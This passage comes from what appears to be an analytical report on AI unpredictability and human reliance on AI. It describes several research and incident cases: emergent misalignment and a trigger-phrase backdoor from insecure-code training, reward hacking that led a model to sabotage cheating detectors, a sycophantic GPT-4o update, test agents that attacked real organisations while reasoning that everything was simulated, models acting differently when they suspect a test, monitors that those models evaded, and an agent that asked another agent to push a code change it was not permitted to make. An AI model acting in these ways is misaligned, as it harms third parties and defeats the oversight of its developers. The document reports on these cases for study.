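- One learned from 6,000 examples of secure code and gave no misaligned answers, so extra training on code was not the cause.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user now explained that it was for a computer security class. It gave almost no misaligned answers either. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and what mattered was that the assistant had apparently deceived someone.
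- One learned to go along with harmful requests. It agreed to them far more often than the insecure-code model did, but it seldom gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model had therefore not just lost its habit of refusing.

In a further experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

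Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. Before publishing, they described the experiments to other researchers and asked what they expected. Most did not foresee the results.

Partial explanations followed within months. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after this kind of training. One feature had become much more active, and it responded most strongly to texts that were largely quotations from villains and other morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the retrained model suppressed them. On this account, GPT-4o had learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and training on insecure code made it more likely to imitate a malicious one.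 Training it further on about 120 examples of good behaviour was enough to undo the change.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied why harmful behaviour spreads beyond the subject a model is trained on. They found that a model could learn to give bad advice on medicine alone only if they also penalised it for changing its answers on other subjects. This narrow solution needed larger changes to the model's weights to perform equally well, so ordinary training reached a broadly harmful solution first.

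In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether telling a model that a bad act is acceptable would limit the damage, as it should if the meaning of the act matters more than the act itself. Their model had learned to cheat in programming exercises and had also begun to do worse things. In 12 percent of runs, for example, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

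That is a success for the explanation, but such effects are still hard to foresee. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds could make it answer other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it listed the telegraph among recent inventions. A bank that trained a chatbot on a few thousand old mortgage letters would presumably test it on mortgages and might never ask a question that revealed such a change.

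### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which by then had hundreds of millions of users. The update was supposed to make the model more helpful and its personality more natural. Users soon noticed that the model praised nearly everything they wrote, which OpenAI had not expected. In examples that spread online, it praised an absurd business idea and congratulated someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April and over the following days published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

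The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One was an additional reward in training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It didn't publish the formula, but a simple version with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the model learns to maximise

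$$R=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{main}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user score has a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 and the main reward has the remaining 0.8, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.66. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.29, so near that point a small change in the weight can reverse which answer the model learns to give.

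The update passed almost every check. It did well on automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, and it passed the safety tests, which were mainly about dangerous answers. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. None of these tests measured flattery. A trial based on whether people like a model will favour one that flatters them, so this trial had the same bias it should have detected in the thumbs-up reward.

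The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new version before release, and some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements and the trial were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers are good.

Flattery was already a known danger. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had found that people who rate answers sometimes prefer a flattering one to a correct one. OpenAI had also warned against flattery in the guidelines for its models. The company could probably have predicted this fault, and it explained it within about a week, but it had not included a test for flattery in its release process.

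### Tests that reached real systems

The Bing and GPT-4o chatbots only produced text, but by 2026 developers were testing agents that worked on computers for many hours at a time. That July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

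The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The incidents happened during tests built by an outside partner. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine, from which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Everyone involved expected both the attacks and the computers to be simulated. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, which is normal in capability tests.

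The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise and attacked it because it shared a name with the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems.

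An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped only about 5 percent of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the whole environment as simulated.

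In July Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had decided this was a mistake. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to take them as signs that the system was real.

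Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", a readiness to cause harm in order to finish a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic suspects that the escapes from test environments happened because badly designed exercises had rewarded cheating. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38 percent of runs. This resembles MacDiarmid's result, but it doesn't show that the real incidents had the same cause.

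### Accidents or unpredictability

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, saw these incidents as a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argued that the basics of cybersecurity still decide how such cases turn out. Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), Glyn Moody objected to headlines about agents going "rogue", saying the word unhelpfully treats software as a person.

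The incidents were certainly accidents, since nobody wanted the models to attack real organisations, but they were also examples of unpredictability. The open connection was an ordinary mistake, but what the models did with it was unpredicted. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models, so it might have foreseen the kind of misconduct, though its checks before release did not show how severe it would be.

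A similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this reading, because AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. McKerchar's side could fairly reply that AISI should not have given the model internet access, and AISI no longer does so as standard.

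These incidents are weaker evidence that relying on opaque systems endangers society, because nobody depended on the models being tested and their operators could stop the tests without losing much.

### When models suspect a test

Developers predict how a model will behave mainly by testing it, but test results are a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

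The effect on a test result is easy to calculate. If a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of runs, misbehaves at rate $h_1$ when it does and at rate $h_0$ when it doesn't, the test will measure

$$r=s\,h_1+(1-s)\,h_0$$

If a model misbehaves 0.1 percent of the time when it treats a situation as a possible test and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, its measured rate of misbehaviour can be far below the true rate. If it treats 90 percent of test runs as possible tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.6 percent. If it treats only 10 percent of real use that way, the true rate there will be about 4.5 percent, nearly eight times higher. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 understated misbehaviour in this way, since the model seemed never to misbehave until researchers suppressed its awareness of the test.

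Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. Such a model may be harmless in real use, or it may decide that things are fake whenever that lets it continue, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. The simulation can't show which is true, because its setting really was fake.

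More realistic tests would help, but language models write the messages from the imaginary people in tests, and these often sound machine-written. OpenAI has had some success with another approach. In June 2026 it reported simulating a model's release using about 1.3 million conversations. Half of its estimates of how often a behaviour would occur were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. The method could not measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

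### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A company with unreliable tests needs other grounds for saying that its models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic offers a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects all of their behaviour. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities or inclinations could change suddenly with size.

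*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. Anthropic later rated it as low.

METR's staff examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe by defeating human oversight, whatever they were inclined to do. The reviewers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make its models behave well.

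METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

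Of the possible reasons for calling the risk low, models' limited ability will probably be the first to stop applying. Models have been improving quickly, and forecasters have often underestimated them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research.

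Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can check such claims properly yet. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

### Precautions that do not need a forecast

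Some safeguards can work even if nobody knows what a model will do. The simplest is to release the model to a few people first. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations and users have 100 million conversations a day, releasing the model to everyone at once will produce 10,000 cases on the first day. Releasing it to only 1 percent of users will produce 100 cases, which should be enough for someone to notice the fault.

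Gradual release depends on people recognising a fault when they see it. Bing's users did so during a limited preview, but the people who first tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it. Gradual release also doesn't help with harm that happens before release, as in the test incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore describes stages inside the company, where a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches the public.

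These reviews are supposed to rest increasingly on safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries require nuclear plant operators to produce one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of ability brings new complications.

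A safety case for training could avoid having to predict a model's behaviour by arguing that the model can't reach the internet, and that a monitor will catch it if it does. These barriers protect well together only if they fail independently, and the Mythos 5 case shows how that assumption can be wrong. When Anthropic ran new monitors on its incident records, those that read a model's reasoning missed the case because the model's bad argument that everything was simulated misled them too, so the same argument got past both barriers. Monitors designed to block escapes as they happened did catch it.

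Developers can also pause training and testing. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI also halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest ones to look for gaps in the containment. AISI suspended its own riskiest tests in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

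OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that ends a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also cuts off output if the switch breaks down. People still have to know when to use it, which is the problem Wiener raised. Anthropic's models worked for up to 34 hours in the incident runs without anyone stopping them, and the January case took about seven months to discover. The pauses in training and testing also all came after something had gone wrong, though they show that a leading company can stop for a week or two while racing its competitors.

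### A compulsory wait

Dario Amodei wants some delays to come before an incident. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, much as Wiener had demanded that people's understanding keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

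Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

Past cases give a rough idea of what a wait might catch. Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within four days. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first reading of the test incidents, which was too generous, so a 14-day wait would have been too short for that revision and a 60-day wait would have been long enough. Neither would have been long enough to find the January incident, which nobody was looking for, so the usefulness of a wait depends on the checking people do during it.

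The wait would also slow progress, by an amount that depends on its length. If a company builds a major model every four months and the whole wait is added to that cycle, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

Some critics think even 90 days is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

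Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make very capable models safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. METR's review found that existing evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. This gives Lifland some support, but it doesn't show that better evidence is many years away.

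Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A law would partly answer this objection, because Anthropic could no longer set its own waiting time. Somebody would still have to decide when a model is enough stronger than the last one to trigger the wait. That decision requires a measure of ability that companies can't easily get around, though not a forecast. A limit based on loss alone would miss much of the recent progress.

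## Growing reliance on AI results that people do not understand, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was able to halt its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn of 2026 because hardly anyone outside the company depended on them. Halting a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day would itself cause harm.

Reliance can turn one surprising fault into a large harm in four ways. If a model handles a huge number of cases, even a rare fault does damage many times. If many institutions use the same model, they can fail at once. People who leave a task to AI may get worse at it, or never learn it. And an institution may get rid of the staff and tools it would need to work without the system, so that it can no longer switch the system off without disrupting its work.

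### Rare faults and simultaneous failures

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times and sees no failure. If the model really fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

A model with a failure rate of 0.3 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 such tests can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a billion uses would produce three million failures. A popular model can reach a billion uses within days, since ChatGPT alone handles billions of queries a week, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026).

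The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But to be equally confident of fewer than 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful now that models so often identify inputs as possible tests.

Shared failure is a different problem. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1 percent chance of a serious lending failure in any year. If they fail for unrelated reasons, about ten fail in a typical year, and the chance of more than 25 is below one in 10,000. The chance that all of them fail in the same year is

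$$0.01^{1000}=10^{-2000}$$

which is as good as never. If they all use one model, and its faults are the only thing that can make them fail, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 fail together. The average is still ten a year, so a regulator who examines the banks one at a time will notice no difference. But when ten banks stop lending, their customers can go to the other 990. When all of them stop, the customers have nowhere to go.

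Real institutions fall somewhere in between. Even if only a tenth of each bank's risk comes from the shared model, all 1,000 will fail together about once in 1,000 years. But the maker of a shared model can afford far more testing than any single bank. If sharing cut each bank's annual risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, there would be a fifth as many failures over the long run, but all 1,000 banks would fail together about every 500 years. Whether that is better depends on how much worse 1,000 simultaneous failures are than 1,000 separate ones.

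Ordinary software can fail in this way too. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Engineers understood the fault almost at once, but if an opaque model failed, they might not know what to repair.

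### Doctors who had AI on some days

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who only watch an automatic system lose the skill to take over from it. The best-known test of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system was on some days and off others because the clinics were taking part in a trial.

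*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before an AI system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

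The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two groups. The clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be partly chance, since an unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to be followed by a more normal rate in the next.

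With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also lower than the earlier 28.4 percent, although the difference is small enough to be chance. This is hard to interpret because most randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors. If it does, a change in the patients would explain why even the assisted rate was no higher than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

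It would also be odd for a skill built up over decades to disappear in three months. The researchers think the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. This lapse of attention could harm a patient as much as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as the first, so the improvement appears not to have lasted.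 The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, so AI did not help them much, and they were not noticeably worse after they stopped using it.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the Norwegian team point out that the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If both results are right, doctors may do worst just after an AI system fails and recover as they get used to working without it. Hospitals would then have more reason to worry about short outages than about giving up AI permanently.

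The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. AI may also help doctors learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

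### Skills that people never acquire

Experiments on learning give clearer results, because researchers can randomly choose who gets help. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, at Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task and offered half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill engineers most need to check an AI's work.

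*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. Participants given AI did better while they had it, but after they lost access to it, they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

Employers could easily miss this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A bank that judges its loan officers by the decisions they make with a network's help will similarly overestimate how well they would do during an outage.

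Nearly all these experiments tested people soon after a short session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The effect on learning seems to depend on the kind of help. In a trial with Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that practising with an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

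The most suggestive case of lasting skill loss involves an automated accounting system, not AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher in Helsinki, of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When the company removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

### Code that AI writes and AI reviews

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock market prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of that year as in 2024.

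Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model may write more of them than a person would for the same task, but somebody has to check them all. If a colleague used to spend ten minutes a day reading one engineer's code, reading 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that human review had become a bottleneck and that developers skimmed many code changes instead of reading them closely. The company now has a team of AI agents review nearly every change, and the share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 percent to 54 percent. Either the agents find many problems that people used to miss, or they comment more freely. Anthropic requires them to write a proof that each problem is real, which should limit needless comments.

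*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy head of security, Clinton, describes how the company divides the work of approving code changes between people and AI. The company sorts its code by risk. People must approve every change to the most sensitive parts, while agents can approve changes elsewhere. Each agent looks for one narrow kind of problem. Staff check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward the risky ones, and test new reviewing agents by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

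Clinton argues that several narrow agents are safer than one general agent because they don't share biases and blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on Claude. Different instructions will make them look for different things, but the agent that wrote the code and every agent that reviews it could still miss a flaw that Claude tends not to recognise. The monitors that read Mythos 5's bad reasoning missed it in much the same way.

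Having people check a random sample of approvals helps, but it can miss errors. If staff check 300 approvals and find nothing wrong, as many as 1 percent of all approvals could still be bad.

The results so far are encouraging. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19 percent of its changes automatically. Intercom doubled the number of updates it released while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent, so downtime per update fell by about two-thirds. Anthropic estimates that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service. People had missed those bugs, so human review is an imperfect standard too.

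One incident shows why Anthropic still requires human checks at certain points. An agent that investigated faults could read records, write documents and post messages, but could not change code. After Anthropic upgraded the underlying model, the agent messaged another copy of Claude that had permission to change code and, without being told to, asked it to push through a fix. A human check stopped the change. Clinton concluded that limits should be based on what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than on its instructions or what people believe it can do.

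Anthropic has studied how AI affects its own engineers and asked how they will keep their technical expertise. Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills by leaving the coding to it. According to Europa Press, the company warned in its prospectus that its measurements arrive late, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration in AI development until after it had happened. It added that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

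### A proof that nobody has to read

People can sometimes safely rely on a result without understanding how AI reached it. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026.

The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It says that certain zeros of a function called zeta all lie on a single line, and one consequence is easier to picture. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\operatorname{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, then for every $x$ of at least 2,657

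$$|\pi(x)-\operatorname{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person reading eight hours a day, at five seconds a line, would need about eight years to finish it. Nobody has to read it all to check the proof, because a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a November 2026 statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude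 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both versions.

People still have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Both are easy to check. The statement takes only a few lines, and mathematicians had written it into Lean's main library before anyone had a proof. The kernel checks every proof the same way regardless of its source, so it doesn't matter that nobody can explain how Claude found the steps.

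Mathematicians may still want to know why the hypothesis is true, and until they do, the proof is an example of what Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt. This example is unusually safe because a proved theorem stays true when conditions change, as in a recession, and its reliability doesn't depend on how many people use it.

The same method can work for some software. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required. The proof took about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, far too much work for most companies. If AI can write such proofs cheaply, engineers could safely accept a good deal of code that they haven't read. But somebody would have to write each specification, which isn't always possible, because a requirement like "treat applicants sensibly" can't yet be made precise in the way that "no customer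 can read another customer's data" can.

### Forecasts with a record

Hurricane forecasters cannot prove in advance that a forecast is right, but they find out within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It had predicted the storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts.

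Nobody can say exactly how an AI weather model gets from today's weather to next week's storm, but its forecasts can soon be checked against what the storm does. A forecast every six hours for a ten-day storm makes 40 forecasts. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so these provide less evidence than 40 separate tests would, but a few busy seasons still provide a lot. The physics of storms also stays the same from year to year, and forecasts don't change a storm's course.

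A model's track record becomes less useful as conditions become less familiar. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed every storm of category 3 or above from the training data of an AI weather model, which then badly underestimated storms of category 5, the strongest. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model did much better, because it could apply what it had learned from the other oceans. A warming climate may bring storms stronger than any on record, and a model with an excellent average score could fail on those.

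Forecasters have protection against this because they still run physics-based models, and a person still issues the official forecast. The physics-based models would be hard to drop, because AI weather models generally learn from reconstructions of past weather made with them and start from an estimate of current conditions produced in much the same way.

### Where neither substitute exists

People can trust the Riemann proof because it meets a precise specification, and they can trust the hurricane model because it gets frequent feedback under fairly stable conditions. The bank's network has neither advantage, because nobody can specify a good lending decision exactly and loans take years to go bad. If the average bad loan takes three years to show and the bank replaces its network every year, its figures on bad loans will describe a network it no longer uses. The economy, unlike a storm,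 also reacts to what lenders do.

Many of the decisions that matter most to society are hard to check. A finance ministry that uses AI to set its budget gets one result a year, and can't find out what a different budget would have done. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can quickly confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but a doctor may learn of a missed one only when the patient gets cancer years later.

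Wood and Rebera propose relying instead on the trained judgment of the people who use the system. They argue that someone with good character, practice and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without being able to explain it. Such a person can notice things that no rule covers, such as a reason not to attack a target that a military system has correctly identified. They also say that people can use up their capacity for judgment, so an officer who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day will not give each one proper thought.

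Their advice is sensible, but trained judgment depends on much the same conditions as a trusted record. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it should be trusted only when a person has had long practice in regular conditions with good feedback. Firefighters get that kind of experience, but stock pickers don't. Judgment is therefore least reliable where people have no other way to check an AI's answers, and lack of practice can weaken it further.

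### A conference that asks for explanations

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to treat human understanding as worth protecting even when an AI's results are correct. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can submit at most five papers each, and all submissions are public and show their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

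The committee had good reason to expect many more submissions. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If every paper gets three reviews, the committee will need almost 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400.

Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?*, also from November 2026, describes a related effort by a group of theory professors. They urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

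A video is a fairly weak test. An author can learn a script that an AI wrote, and a recording can't answer questions, so the professors' proposal for hiring is stricter. But the video rightly makes authors work on explaining their paper. Anyone can produce a paper quickly with AI, whereas learning to explain one still takes time, and an author who has to do it may find a gap in the argument or discover that the result is less interesting than it looked. The rule also maintains a supply of people who can understand later results. It would be harder to introduce in business, because researchers at a conference can all agree to do the extra work, while a company that made somebody explain every AI decision would fall behind competitors that didn't.

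### Working without the AI

There is little evidence on whether institutions could keep operating if their AI systems failed. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* notes that most studies observe people while the AI is available, which doesn't show how much they depend on it. For this study, office workers instead kept diaries during four days without language models.

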